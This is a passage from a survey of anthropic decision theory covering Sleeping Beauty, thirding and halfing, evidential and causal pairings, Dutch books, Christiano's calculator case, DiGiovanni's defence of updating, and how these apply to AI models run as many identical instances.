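This is highest when p is 0 or 1, since any other value risks separating the copies. So the courier should always choose the same door. But the guard then waits at that door, which makes the other one better for the courier, so there is no pair of strategies that both sides would keep. An evidential courier has the same difficulty, because she has only one information set and believes both copies will follow whatever she decides.

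Causal couriers can settle. If both choose the left door and the guard waits there, they get 4. A copy who switched by herself would reduce this to nothing, so she stays. The causal courier's inability to move both copies at once, which made Wei Dai's driver do badly, is what gives this game an equilibrium. If both copies could see the same coin toss, they could also choose a door together at random, and the guard would no longer know where to wait. (The numbers and the version with couriers are original.)

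In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare Nash equilibria with evidential and causal multiselves equilibria in games with any number of players. An evidential agent controls her action throughout her current information set, while a causal agent controls it only at her current decision point. They measure every change by its effect on the payoff as judged before the game, even though the agent makes the change during the game. They argue that this suits AI systems and teams, whose choices should serve the overall result.

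This approach makes credences unnecessary. The ex ante effect of a small change at one decision point is already weighted by how often play reaches it, which is the weight a thirder would give it. The ex ante effect of changing a whole information set depends on each complete path only once, as in the double-halfer's calculation. If the overall payoff is the standard, each decision theory therefore comes with the belief rule that makes it safe, without anyone choosing between 1/2 and 1/3. (This comparison is an original gloss on the paper.)

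It also avoids division by zero. An agent who calculates the value of an act from her present position has to divide by the probability that she reaches it, or by her average number of visits. If her strategy never takes her there, both are zero, and she would have to form beliefs about an event that she considered impossible. Her effect on the ex ante payoff in that case is zero.

None of these rules gives back what the agent loses by forgetting. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, study how much a player would gain from a perfect memory. The original driver would get 4 instead of 4/3, because he could continue at the first exit and leave at the second. The gain can be arbitrarily large, and depends partly on how many times in a row the player enters the same information set. Suppose, for example, that a driver must take the tenth of ten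 identical exits to get home, and nothing else is worth anything to him. With a perfect memory he always succeeds. Without one, his best plan is to continue with probability 9/10, which gets him home less than 4 per cent of the time. (The ten-exit example is original.)

In games with other players, improving one player's memory can make everyone worse off, because the others may trust her less once she can remember. The value of recall then reflects more than the payoff she loses through her own failures to coordinate.

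### Choices linked only within an information set

All these models hold the agent's behaviour at other information sets fixed while she considers a change at one. A causal reasoner would do this anyway, but for an evidential reasoner it is a substantial assumption, because she should take account of whatever her act indicates. In these models, her act is perfect evidence of what she does when she has the same information, and no evidence of what she does when her information differs.

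In a comment on Taylor's post, Oesterheld acknowledged that his result fails without this restriction and cited Conitzer's example of white, black and grey rooms. In Tewolde and colleagues' model, the white and black rooms are separate information sets, so an evidential Beauty in a white room ignores what she would do in a black one and refuses the bookmaker's second ticket. The theorem is correct, but it does not cover the Dutch book against evidential double-halfers.

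More links between different information sets would help an agent in other games. If Beauty takes her Monday press as evidence that she presses the same button on Tuesday, pressing Left is worth 1 to her and pressing Right is worth 2, so she is no longer stuck with Left. An evidential theorist who disallows such links to protect Beauty in the coloured rooms also gives up this advantage.

Oesterheld proposes, roughly, that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. Beauty would then treat the white and black rooms alike, as places where she might be. If she also ignores which of the two colours she sees, all four possible worlds remain, her credence that the second coin landed on "opposite" is 1/2, and she values the ticket at −3, as she did before the experiment. This application of the proposal to the rooms is original to this report. Conitzer's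 complaint that only the bets distinguish white and black rooms from grey ones would still need an answer.

Wei Dai suggested going further, so that the agent would stop ruling out courses of events that don't contain her present observation and form realistic beliefs about what her choice indicates elsewhere. That would bring her close to UDT1.0. Oesterheld agreed that evidential double-halfers coordinate poorly across observations, but saw no way to fix this within evidential decision theory. Because an agent may prefer different policies after different observations, he thought only the ex ante perspective could give her consistent preferences over policies.

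Information sets also cannot represent partial correlation between copies. Two copies with slightly different inputs may choose alike nine times out of ten, but the models must treat them as either a single chooser or unconnected ones. Even within an information set, the models assume that each copy makes its own random draw, which is false of copies of a program that run from the same random seed. If the original driver used the same draw at both exits, he would either take the first exit or miss both, and could never get home. Continuing with probability p would then give him an expected utility of only p, so he would do best to always continue.

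## Whether updating and evidential choice count copies twice (2011 to 2026)

An evidential thirder loses money on Briggs's bets because the extra tails awakening raises both her credence in tails and the winnings she expects if the coin lands tails. Writers have disagreed since 2011 about whether this double counting is an error and, if it is, whether to correct her beliefs or her decision rule.

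An early version of the worry comes from a mailing-list discussion of a story in Bostrom's doctoral thesis. In the story, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which otherwise seem equally likely. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Just before an experiment that would settle the matter, a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more probable, as SIA implies.

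A participant in the discussion added a decision to the story. Suppose the larger world contains a trillion identical copies of the region where the physicists live, so whoever decides about the experiment decides in all of them. The experiment costs $1 in each region. Skipping it and assuming the larger world is real costs x dollars if the smaller world is real, and nothing otherwise.

If the person in charge thinks of herself as deciding for every copy, she counts a cost of a trillion dollars in the larger world. The number of copies is then already in the payoff, so she should leave the two theories equally likely. She runs the experiment if x is more than a trillion and one. If she thinks of herself as only one of the copies, she counts a single dollar, and she needs SIA's credences to reach the same threshold. If she uses SIA's credences and also counts everybody's dollar, she skips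 the experiment unless x is more than about 10²⁴. (The last figure is an original calculation.)

The argument implied that a person's credence in the two theories could depend on how much she values copies. Someone might think a trillion identical people losing a dollar each is no worse than one person losing a dollar. A single copy with those values would have to consider the two theories equally likely for her choice to match the one she would make for all the copies. The participant found this dependence unsatisfactory but could not see how to avoid it.

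### Armstrong on responsibility

Armstrong's technical report *Anthropics* (2012) treats the problem as one of responsibility for a joint decision. Armstrong argues that the debate has focused too much on probabilities and too little on whether the copies see themselves as acting together. A copy with individual responsibility counts only her own share of what the copies achieve, while a copy with total responsibility counts all of it.

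Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The table gives the highest price she will pay.

| | Individual responsibility | Total responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | £0.67 | £0.80 |
| SSA | £0.50 | £0.67 |

From Sunday's standpoint, the coupons are worth buying at any price below £0.67, because she buys two if the coin lands tails and one if it lands heads. SIA with individual responsibility and SSA with total responsibility both give this price. These two combinations correspond to Briggs's safe pairings, and the other two correspond to the crossed pairings.

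Responsibility is not quite the same thing as a decision theory, though. Suppose Beauty votes at each awakening on a single investment, which goes ahead only if she votes for it every time. It gains £3 on tails and loses £4 on heads, so on Sunday she expects to lose 50p on average. With SIA and individual responsibility, she claims half of the gain on tails. Her expected value is 2/3 × 1.50 − 1/3 × 4, which is negative, so she votes against it. But a causal thirder who expects to vote in favour on the other day sees that her own vote is decisive. She credits it with the full £3 and votes in favour. (The figures are original, but the vote comes from Armstrong's discussions of the problem.)

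A critic objected that decision theory is about achieving one's goals, and asked why an agent should care how much credit she deserves. Dividing a payoff by the number of copies also seems arbitrary, since it cancels the number by which SIA multiplied the probability. This is a good objection to responsibility as a justification for either rule, but it doesn't refute the point that Beauty's choices alone don't reveal her credences. The division also cancels the multiplication only if both use the same number, and the numbers can differ when copies with different evidence decide together, as in Conitzer's white and black rooms.

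Armstrong concludes that the failure of Dutch books to separate SIA from SSA is one of the strongest reasons to think ordinary probability is unsuitable here. His anthropic decision theory, first published in 2011, uses no self-locating credences. The agent uses the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, her own values, and "self-confirming linkings" between decisions. A linking restricts the combinations of choices that several agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when they all believe it. For example, two identical copies who believe they will choose alike will do so. The belief that they will choose differently does not confirm itself, because they reason identically from it and still choose alike. The agent accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then chooses the act with the best expected outcome.

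The most Beauty will pay for the coupon now depends on what she cares about. If she wants the money for a cause that all her copies share, or adds up the welfare of every copy, she will pay up to £0.67. If she cares about the copies' average welfare, the same gain to two copies counts no more than that gain to one copy on its own, and her limit is £0.50. If she also includes a large population of other people in the average, her limit rises towards £0.67, much as adding bystanders to SSA's reference class moves a halfer's credence towards 1/3.

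Selfish copies are harder to deal with. Suppose two possible women, Beauty and Snow White, are alike in every way. On heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each, and on tails both do. If Beauty cares only about the woman with her own body, her coupon is worth

¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x)

and she pays up to £0.67. If on heads she identifies with whichever woman exists, the first weight rises to ½ and her limit falls to £0.50. So the disagreement between halfers and thirders has become a disagreement about what selfishness means. A causal reasoner can also complain that linkings assume evidential reasoning from the start, an objection that Armstrong anticipates.

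### The calculator that 99 copies in 100 can trust

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published a case that *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* treats as a standard statement of the double-counting objection. An agent thinks a mathematical statement X is 50 per cent likely to be true. She checks it on a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time, and the result is "true". Somebody then offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if it is false. No drug is involved, and she knows how many copies exist. The problem is to find the largest L she should accept.

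Christiano thinks the answer is obviously $99, since she should be 99 per cent confident. But suppose her universe is so large that N copies of her face this choice, each with a separate calculator. She cares about their total winnings and expects every copy who sees the same answer to choose as she does. The number of copies who see "true" is 0.99N if X is true and 0.01N if X is false.

Before using the calculator, she would approve a plan to accept the bet on seeing "true" if

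½ × 0.99N × 1 > ½ × 0.01N × L

which holds for L below 99. After she sees "true" and updates, she replaces each ½ with her new credence:

0.99 × 0.99N × 1 > 0.01 × 0.01N × L

Now she accepts any L below 9,801, which is 99 times 99. One factor of 99 comes from her belief that X is true, which is based on the calculator's reliability. The other comes from the number of copies who bet with her, because 99 times as many of them see "true" if X is true as if it is false. Odds of 9,801 to 1 correspond to a confidence of about 99.99 per cent.

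The four pairings give the following results.

| | Credence in X after seeing "true" | Most she will risk to win $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | 99% | $99 |
| Evidential, double-halfing | 50% | $99 |
| Evidential, thirding | 99% | $9,801 |
| Causal, double-halfing | 50% | $1 |

At L = 1,000, the evidential thirder values the bet at 0.88N dollars, although the plan to accept it was worth about −4.5N dollars beforehand. A bookmaker can make the copies' loss certain by first selling each of them an even bet of $5 that X is false. If X is true, the copies together lose $5N on this and win back only $0.99N. If X is false, they win $5N and then lose $10N. (This Dutch book is original.)

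Christiano keeps the factor that comes from counting copies, because an evidential reasoner who cares about them all can't ignore how many are affected, and he drops the factor that comes from updating. In his view, the usual reasons for updating concern how to bet or what to expect to see, and neither gives an impartial agent a reason to update before she evaluates her choice. He thinks she should use her prior probabilities and let the evidence enter through the number of copies who see it. Updating then describes part of that calculation.

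An evidential double-halfer already behaves this way, but the table shows that her opinion about a piece of arithmetic depends on whether the universe contains distant copies of her. If it does, some copy sees "true" whether or not X is true, so the reading rules out no world and her credence in X stays at 50 per cent. If she were the only person with a calculator, the same rule would raise it to 99 per cent. She bets sensibly in both cases, but most people would want to say that she has learned something about X even when there are copies.

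Several readers disputed the calculation. One suggested that the agent should also consider the copies who see "false". If she expects every copy to bet on whatever its own calculator says, then 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose whether or not X is true, and she will risk at most $99 even after updating. But if the bookmaker offers no bet to copies who see "false", the extra factor returns. The factor also disappears if she cares only about her own money, because she then values the bet at 0.99 − 0.01L.

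Another reader described how training could produce the same mistake. In reinforcement learning, a program becomes more likely to repeat acts that have led to reward. Suppose many identical copies learn together, and each receives a reward proportional to the group's total winnings. When the bet wins, 0.99N copies each get a reward for 0.99N dollars. When it loses, 0.01N copies each get a penalty for 0.01N × L dollars. The number of copies enters the total reinforcement twice, so the program learns to accept the bet for values of L up to $9,801.

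### Evidence from a proof

If evidential reasoners shouldn't update on what they observe, one might ask whether they can still learn from a mathematical proof. In a discussion that continued into the spring of 2026, a commenter on Christiano's argument tried to extend it to proofs. In the example, two independent statements are each 50 per cent likely to be true. Half the copies try to prove one statement and half try to prove the other, and every copy succeeds if her statement is true. X is the claim that both statements are true. A copy who has proved her statement has credence 1/2 in X, and she expects those who have proved the other statement to choose as she does. If she accepts a bet on X, she therefore expects twice as many copies to accept it if X is true as if X is false.

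The commenter's bookmaker makes one offer before she tries to prove her statement and another if she succeeds.

| | Both statements true | Only hers true | Hers false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the proof | −$1.00 | +$1.10 | $0 |
| After the proof | +$0.70 | −$1.20 | no offer |
| Total | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | $0 |

She likes the second offer because she counts the $0.70 twice, so she values the offer at ½ × $1.40 − ½ × $1.20, or 10 cents. Together, the offers can't make her money, and she loses money whenever her statement is true.

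Another commenter pointed out that the bets closely match Conitzer's for the twins in white and black rooms, and that an experiment could replace the proof. As in those rooms, double-halfing doesn't prevent the loss, because a copy who proves her statement rules out the worlds in which it is false and also reaches a credence of 1/2 in X. The commenter took Conitzer's result as a reason for evidential reasoners not to update on observations at all, even by ruling out worlds, but was less sure about giving up logical updating, since the argument needs a link between copies who have proved different things.

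### Buy and copy

A comment from January 2026 contains what its author considers a fairly decisive argument against the evidential thirder. In the example, the thirder wants to give as much money as possible to a charity. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100, which is worth only $1 on average. But she can cheaply create copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. She considers buying the ticket and, if she wins, donating the prize and making 1,000 copies of herself as she is now, wondering whether to adopt this plan.

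If she adopts the plan, there are 1,001 positions like hers when the ticket wins and only one when it loses. Thirding therefore gives a win a credence of

(0.01 × 1,001) ÷ (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

She expects the plan to raise $91 for the charity, compared with $10 if she donates directly. With more copies, she could make herself almost certain of winning any lottery.

The charity gets the prize once, however many copies there are, so she isn't counting winnings twice. Her mistake, if it is one, is to choose an act because it would be good news about where she is. Both safe pairings avoid this. For an evidential double-halfer, the original woman has this evidence whether she wins or loses, so the chance of a win stays at 1 per cent and the ticket is worth $1. A causal thirder who expected to follow the plan would give herself only a 1/11 chance of being the original. But her decision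 has an effect only if she is the original, and in that case buying the ticket costs the charity $9 on average, so she donates the $10. (These comparisons are this report's own.) The commenter later came to believe that a more complicated scheme, which adds a Dutch book, also works against evidential double-halfers.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* had already discussed this type of case, which it calls "managing the anthropic news". It concedes that the behaviour is counterintuitive but compares it to the behaviour targeted by older objections to evidential decision theory, such as XOR blackmail. In that problem, a perfect predictor sends a letter demanding money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has happened, or the reader will pay. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying means there has been no disaster. The essay argues that anyone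 who accepts this result has no special reason to be troubled when the news concerns copies.

### Binding oneself on Sunday

Anthony DiGiovanni wrote that essay in 2024. He uses "anthropically updating" to mean using either SIA or SSA with a reference class of all observers at all moments. Both rules give 99 per cent in the calculator case. He criticizes a view he calls pragmatism. It holds that an updating rule is reasonable only if one uses it to choose acts and those acts meet standards such as avoiding Dutch books, and that there is no other reason to prefer one rule to another.

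DiGiovanni first asks whether Beauty can commit herself before Briggs's experiment. If she can, she sees on Sunday that accepting every bet guarantees a loss, so she binds herself to take only the Sunday bet, and no bookmaker can exploit her. If she can't, she wakes up believing that tails is likely enough to make the waking bet worth taking. She should therefore accept the waking bet, since the Sunday bet she has already made doesn't affect its value.

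DiGiovanni rejects the objection that an agent who binds herself to ignore her updated beliefs doesn't really accept them, arguing that evidential decision theory ranks only available acts. A commitment removes some acts, but her beliefs can still guide her whenever she has a decision to make.

Another objection is that Beauty should always act on the plan that looked best beforehand, whether or not she committed to it. DiGiovanni can't refute someone who takes this as a basic principle, but he sees no reason to accept it. In his view, once Beauty has woken up, she cares about the world she is in, and the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He also points out that this principle already contains the conclusion the Dutch book was supposed to establish.

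In an addendum, he recommends Brian Hedden's work on time-slice rationality, which is a precedent for his defence. Hedden holds that what is rational for a person to do at a given time depends only on her state of mind at that time. On this view, Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday are like two people who each act reasonably but together lose money. Armstrong likewise thinks that the Dutch books of Hitchcock and Briggs need an extra principle, which lets an agent commit her later selves unless they have forgotten the commitment or want something different. On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves, but on Monday she can't commit the one who wakes on Tuesday.

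All this explains why Beauty need not be making a mistake when she accepts the waking bet. It doesn't get her money back. Judged on Sunday, a plan to accept the waking bets loses $5 on average, so she would pay almost that much for a way to bind herself, while an evidential double-halfer would have no use for one. Commitment is also no help against "buy and copy", since the bad choice there is itself a commitment, and she can aim the new copies at whatever moment she makes it. (These two points are original.)

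Wei Dai raised a different difficulty in the comments. An agent often can't commit to a particular act, because her later self will know more about what is best. She could instead adopt updateless decision theory, starting from her present probabilities. If most agents have good reason to do this, most decisions in the universe will eventually come from agents who no longer update. Dai found it strange that a correct way of forming beliefs would go almost unused.

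DiGiovanni replied that those agents stop updating because their earlier selves bound them to, whereas nobody has bound him. He added that an agent who makes the change today should keep everything she has learned so far and refuse to update only on what comes later. Dai asked why she should stop there. If her 15-year-old self had known about the idea, she would have made the same resolution with the probabilities she had then, and she could now decide to act as if she had. DiGiovanni saw no mistake to correct, since he isn't bound now by a plan that would have suited his younger self. Dai replied that human minds run on ideas rather than a fixed decision theory, so it isn't obvious which probabilities a person should go back to.

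### Red jackets

DiGiovanni argues that declining to update is not a reliable remedy, even by the pragmatist's standard. The result that protects evidential double-halfers requires that an agent act exactly like everyone who shares her evidence and like nobody else, and that she care about those people's payoffs as much as her own. Conitzer's coloured rooms example violates the first condition by linking the choices of people whose evidence differs. DiGiovanni constructs a case in which people share all their evidence but might choose differently.

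Ten people are in a room, each hidden from the others. If a fair coin lands heads, one person chosen at random gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, everybody does. Each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays 1 + C dollars on heads and costs $1 on tails. They all know that they think in the same way, but unconscious differences might still lead them to different decisions.

Judged before the toss, each person has a 1/20 chance of being the one who wins and a 1/2 chance of losing a dollar. A plan to accept is therefore worth

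½ × 1/10 × (1 + C) − ½ × 1

which is negative if C is below 9. A double-halfer who finds herself in a red jacket leaves heads at 1/2, because somebody was going to wear one in either case. If she is selfish, she compares 1 + C with a single dollar and accepts for any positive C. Updating would have protected her. Both SIA and the wide form of SSA put heads at 1/11, and a selfish agent with that credence demands a C of at least 9.

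Partial correlation produces a smaller error. Let d be the amount by which her acceptance raises the probability that each of the other nine accepts, and suppose she cares about all of them. The table shows the win she demands on heads for each dollar at risk, which should be $10.

| d | Evidential, not updating | Evidential, updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.2 | $2.80 | $28.00 |
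| 0.8 | $8.20 | $82.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $100.00 |

In DiGiovanni's terms, someone who declines to update so as not to count the other people twice may fail to count them even once. But the table also shows that updating gives exactly the right price when the choices are unconnected and does badly when they are closely connected. By ratio, updating comes nearer to $10 than not updating only while d is below about 0.24. (The table and this threshold are original to this report.) If people reason alike, as DiGiovanni stipulates, the agent who declines to update will usually make the smaller mistake.

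The selfish version is stronger because it doesn't depend on how closely the choices match. Christiano explicitly assumes that the agent cares equally about every copy, so his argument gives a selfish agent no reason to stop updating.

### Beliefs that change with one's values

The jackets lead to what may be DiGiovanni's best argument. On the pragmatist view, someone who rejects evidential decision theory should update fully, someone who accepts it should not update at all, and someone who is unsure should presumably update partially. A selfish person should also update more than a generous one. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject where a person's beliefs about the world should depend this way on her views about how to act.

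Joe Carlsmith, whose thesis *A Stranger Priority?* (2022) examines the debate between SIA and SSA, has expressed a similar doubt elsewhere. He is surprised that some writers would change their beliefs in order to bet a certain way when they could simply bet that way. He adds that plans made in advance conflict with later choices in many problems that don't involve copies, and that "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing" is not an attractive policy in those problems. DiGiovanni quotes these remarks but isn't sure that Carlsmith would approve of accepting the waking bet.

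One reader agreed that it is bizarre to tailor beliefs to a decision theory but took this as a sign that something is wrong with the combination. Painters can make purple by adding red before blue or after it, but that doesn't mean they should add red twice. Similarly, one can account for Beauty's extra tails awakening by doubling either a probability or a payoff. Either gives the same product, but doubling both counts the extra awakening twice.

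DiGiovanni rejects the comparison because the two methods of mixing paint have the same purpose, whereas SIA is a rule for belief and evidential decision theory is a rule for choice. He also denies that he is trying to choose the plan that looked best beforehand, which is what making purple represents in the analogy. The reader replied that correct odds are the ones that lead to winning. That standard is not fully neutral, because what counts as winning depends on whether one judges from Sunday or from the present awakening.

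Another problem with Christiano's argument is that he lets simplicity influence an evidential reasoner's prior, even though favoring simple theories doesn't protect anyone from Dutch books. DiGiovanni asks why such considerations may guide the choice of a prior but not the choice of an updating rule. He also imagines a life with only one decision, in which a bookmaker could not offer a second bet and there would be no long run. A person living that life would still have reason to think some things more likely than others.

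Years earlier, Armstrong's readers had made the related point that even if self-locating credences don't determine what Beauty should do, she can still ask what she expects to see when she looks at a calendar. Armstrong doubted that such questions always have answers. He asked whether two identical copies who are about to merge into one each have a 50 per cent chance of dying. This case is hard, but it is much further from ordinary experience than looking at a calendar.

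### How likely was I to exist?

If beliefs don't have to be justified by bets, they need another justification, and DiGiovanni derives one from ordinary probability. To update on "I observe x", we need the probability of that observation in each possible world W. He splits that probability into the probability that I exist in W and the probability that, if I do, I am one of the observers who see x.

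Suppose that "I" refers to a first-person perspective, which could equally well have belonged to any observer in the world. The second probability is then the number who see x divided by the number of all observers. The result depends on the other factor:

If I was certain to exist in W: [number who see x] ÷ [number of all observers]

If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers: [number who see x], times a constant

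The upper line is SSA with the widest reference class, and the lower one is SIA. In the red-jacket case, both make the jacket ten times as likely on tails as on heads, because there are ten people with either result.

A double-halfer rejects the assumption about perspectives. She says she could only have been the person she is, so there was never a draw that might have made her someone else. DiGiovanni thinks this has some merit and admits that "How likely was I to exist?" is a strange question. His critic in the comments objected that he notes the attractions of one view and then assumes the other. That is a little unfair, since he claims only that his assumption is plausible, but the derivation won't persuade anyone who finds the idea of such a draw meaningless.

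DiGiovanni finds wide SSA somewhat more convincing than SIA on this approach, but wide SSA has betting problems of its own. If the experiment's awakenings are the only observers, it is the same as Lewis's rule, and an agent who follows that rule loses money on Draper and Pust's bets. If the reference class also includes billions of other observers, the loss shrinks to almost nothing, but wide SSA then nearly agrees with SIA, and an evidential reasoner again counts her tails awakenings twice.

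## AI systems that run as many instances (2019 to 2026)

AI systems can be copied or made to forget without the drug or duplicating machine used in versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem. An operator can run many copies (instances) of one AI model at once, give each the same input, and prevent them from seeing what the others do. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economists have paid less attention to games of imperfect recall partly because it is usually impossible, or wrong, to make human players forget things. The designers of an AI system can decide exactly what it remembers, and they may want it to forget, for example to protect privacy when one system serves many users.

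Training also runs exact copies of a model on the same input. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes a run in which 16 copies of the language model Kimi K2.6 answered each of 32 prompts at every step. Each step therefore had 512 instances, and each instance received the same prompt as 15 others.

Conitzer restates the Sleeping Beauty problem for self-driving cars. A car's AI takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI takes over, how likely is it that the driver is careful?

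The answer depends partly on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the software of the whole fleet, both kinds of driver certainly exist and a third of all takeovers involve a careful one, so halfers and thirders can agree on 1/3. If the agent is the AI of a single car and doesn't know which kind of driver it has, they disagree again. (This comparison is original.) Conitzer thinks designers have to choose where one agent ends and the next begins. Cars of the same make may share software and data, so it is awkward to call each one a separate agent, but an owner may still expect her car to put her safety first.

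Drawing on Briggs's proof, Conitzer suggests that it may not matter which rule for self-locating belief a designer gives an AI system, as long as the designer combines it with the right decision theory. One could also skip the beliefs and compare whole policies, but he expects that to be hard in complex environments, where it helps to work out what is likely before deciding what to do.

### One request, one instance or a thousand

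An original example shows how much the pairing can matter at this scale. A fair coin determines how many instances of a model receive a request to approve some action. One instance receives it on heads and 1,000 do on tails, all with the same input and no way to communicate. Each approval gains 1 on tails, and the single approval loses L on heads. Each instance's utility is the total payoff across all instances.

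Before the toss, a plan to approve has an expected value of ½ × 1,000 − ½ × L, so the best policy is to approve when L is below 1,000. The table lists the limit for each pairing.

| Pairing | Credence in tails | Gain it counts on tails | Approves when L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | 1,000/1,001 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Evidential, double-halfing | 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Causal, double-halfing | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
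| Evidential, thirding | 1,000/1,001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The crossed pairings are wrong by a factor of a thousand here, compared with a factor of two in Beauty's case. If L is 10,000, the evidential thirder values approving the plan at about 989, although it loses 4,500 on average. If L is 100, the causal double-halfer rejects the plan, although it gains 450 on average.

It isn't always clear how many instances there are. Suppose that on tails the operator runs every request twice as a precaution and throws away one of the two answers. A causal thirder who counts 2,000 instances gives tails twice as much weight as before, but also knows that half of those instances have no effect, so approving gains 0.5 on average and the limit is still 1,000. An evidential double-halfer doesn't use the count in forming beliefs, and only 1,000 approvals take effect, so that limit is also unchanged. The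 crossed pairings do change. The evidential thirder's limit rises to 2,000,000 and the causal double-halfer's falls to 0.5, although the backup runs make no difference to anyone. (These figures are original, as are the other calculations for this example.)

### Different prompts, random draws and separate users

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that an AI agent built on a language model rarely meets an exact copy of itself. A copy would need the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

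Even small differences in wording can shift an evidential double-halfer's credence away from 1/2. Suppose each request uses one of a million equally likely wordings, unrelated to the coin. If tails produces a thousand requests and heads produces one, any particular wording is almost a thousand times as likely to appear under tails. Reading its own prompt therefore raises the double-halfer's credence in tails from 1/2 to about 99.9 per cent, as seeing the coloured paper raised Technicolor Beauty's.

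Its decision now depends on which other instances it expects to choose alike. If it links its choice only to instances with exactly the same wording, it usually counts only itself, and its limit stays at 1,000. But the wording is irrelevant, so it has good reason to expect all the instances to make the same decision. It then counts the full gain of 1,000 as well and approves whenever L is below about 999,500, almost the same limit as the evidential thirder's.

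Conitzer exploited this weakness with white and black rooms, but any large deployment with varied prompts could produce it without a bookmaker to design the colours. The causal thirder still stops at 1,000. An evidential reasoner can also stop there if it chooses one response for all the wordings and judges it by the probabilities from before it read its own wording, which amounts to following the ex ante optimal policy.

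Random sampling weakens the link between instances' choices even when their prompts are identical. A language model normally assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the software draws one at random. Two instances with the same weights and prompt therefore have effectively the same probability of approving, but one may approve while the other refuses. How much one choice indicates about the others depends on how uncertain the model is about its own probability of approving. If it is certain that it approves half the time, its approval is no evidence about the other instances. If it is certain that it either always approves or always refuses, but not which, its approval shows that the others approve too.

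Between these extremes is a model that considers every probability of approving from 0 to 1 equally likely. It expects two-thirds of the other instances to approve if it approves, and one-third if it refuses. To an evidential double-halfer, approving is worth 1 + 999/3, or 334, on tails, so it stops at 334 when it should stop at 1,000. An evidential thirder stops at 334,000. The causal thirder's limit stays the same.

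The game-theoretic models avoid this problem by letting the agent choose the probability itself and assuming every copy uses it. It is less clear that a language model does this when it reasons to a single answer.

Instances may also work for different people. An evidential double-halfer that cares only about its own user's money makes the same mistake as the selfish person in the red jacket and stops at L = 1. Both thirders stop at L = 1,000. That would suit a user who knows in advance that she is one of 1,000 customers and that any of them could be the one affected on heads.

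In these bets, causal thirding depends least on how well the instances match, but it can lose that advantage in games that aren't additive, such as Three Awakenings.

### An agent that may be a prediction

In Newcomb's problem, as Cooper and colleagues point out, even a causal reasoner may take one box if it could be the simulation that the predictor uses to decide whether to fill the opaque box. Suppose it gives equal credence to being real and being the simulation, and cares about the real agent's money in either case. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is real, so it is better by

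½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

and the causal reasoner takes one box.

The agent's belief rule starts to matter if the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. It simulates the agent and follows the result on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. The agent makes one decision on heads and two on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A halfer therefore has credence 1/4 that it is the simulation, and a thirder has credence 1/3.

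With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take only the opaque one. To separate them, let the transparent box hold s dollars. Judged in advance, taking one box is better if s is below $500,000. The causal thirder compares a third of $1,000,000 with two-thirds of s and gets the same limit. The causal halfer compares a quarter of $1,000,000 with three-quarters of s, and starts taking both boxes when s reaches about $333,333. (The variation with s is original.)

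Cooper and colleagues then ask whether this method works for any link between an agent and its surroundings, including links that involve no obvious simulation. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice and forgets the first decision. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

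1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Three simulations of Dorothea can produce this arbitrary-looking curve. With probability 5/6, Theodora takes the action that most of the simulations choose, and otherwise she takes the other action. Theodora decides twice, with three simulations each time, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea is a thirder, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

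With these beliefs, a causal Dorothea has no reason to depart from any of three plans. The best plan is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth about 2.08, and cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, the worst plan of all, is worth about 1.68. A causal reasoner with the new beliefs can therefore follow the best policy, but the beliefs do not lead her to it, much as with the absent-minded driver.

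An exact model of this kind exists only if the link is a polynomial of a certain form, which a fixed number of independent simulations can reproduce. If the link is continuous but lacks this form, a series of models with more and more simulations can approximate it, and some of their stable policies approach the best one.

If the link is also differentiable, the agent doesn't need to suppose that anyone is running simulations. Cooper and colleagues define a rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, that gives more credence to positions where behaviour responds more strongly to a small change in the agent's policy. The best policy is always stable for a causal reasoner who uses this rule. Strangely, though, the agent may have to give some credence to being a part of its environment that is not running a copy of it.

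The method fails if the link has sudden jumps. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's code and fills the opaque box only if the agent takes one box with probability 0.9 or more. The best policy is to do so with probability exactly 0.9, whether the transparent box holds $1,000 or $2,000. To be content with a random choice, a causal reasoner must value both acts equally. But if it is the real agent, taking both boxes gains twice as much in the second case as in the first, so no fixed set of beliefs can make the acts equal in both. (This example is original.)

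Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for one problem with a jump, no reasonable belief rule makes the best policy stable. They call a rule reasonable if it gives some credence to being each exact copy that may exist and none to positions that can't occur.

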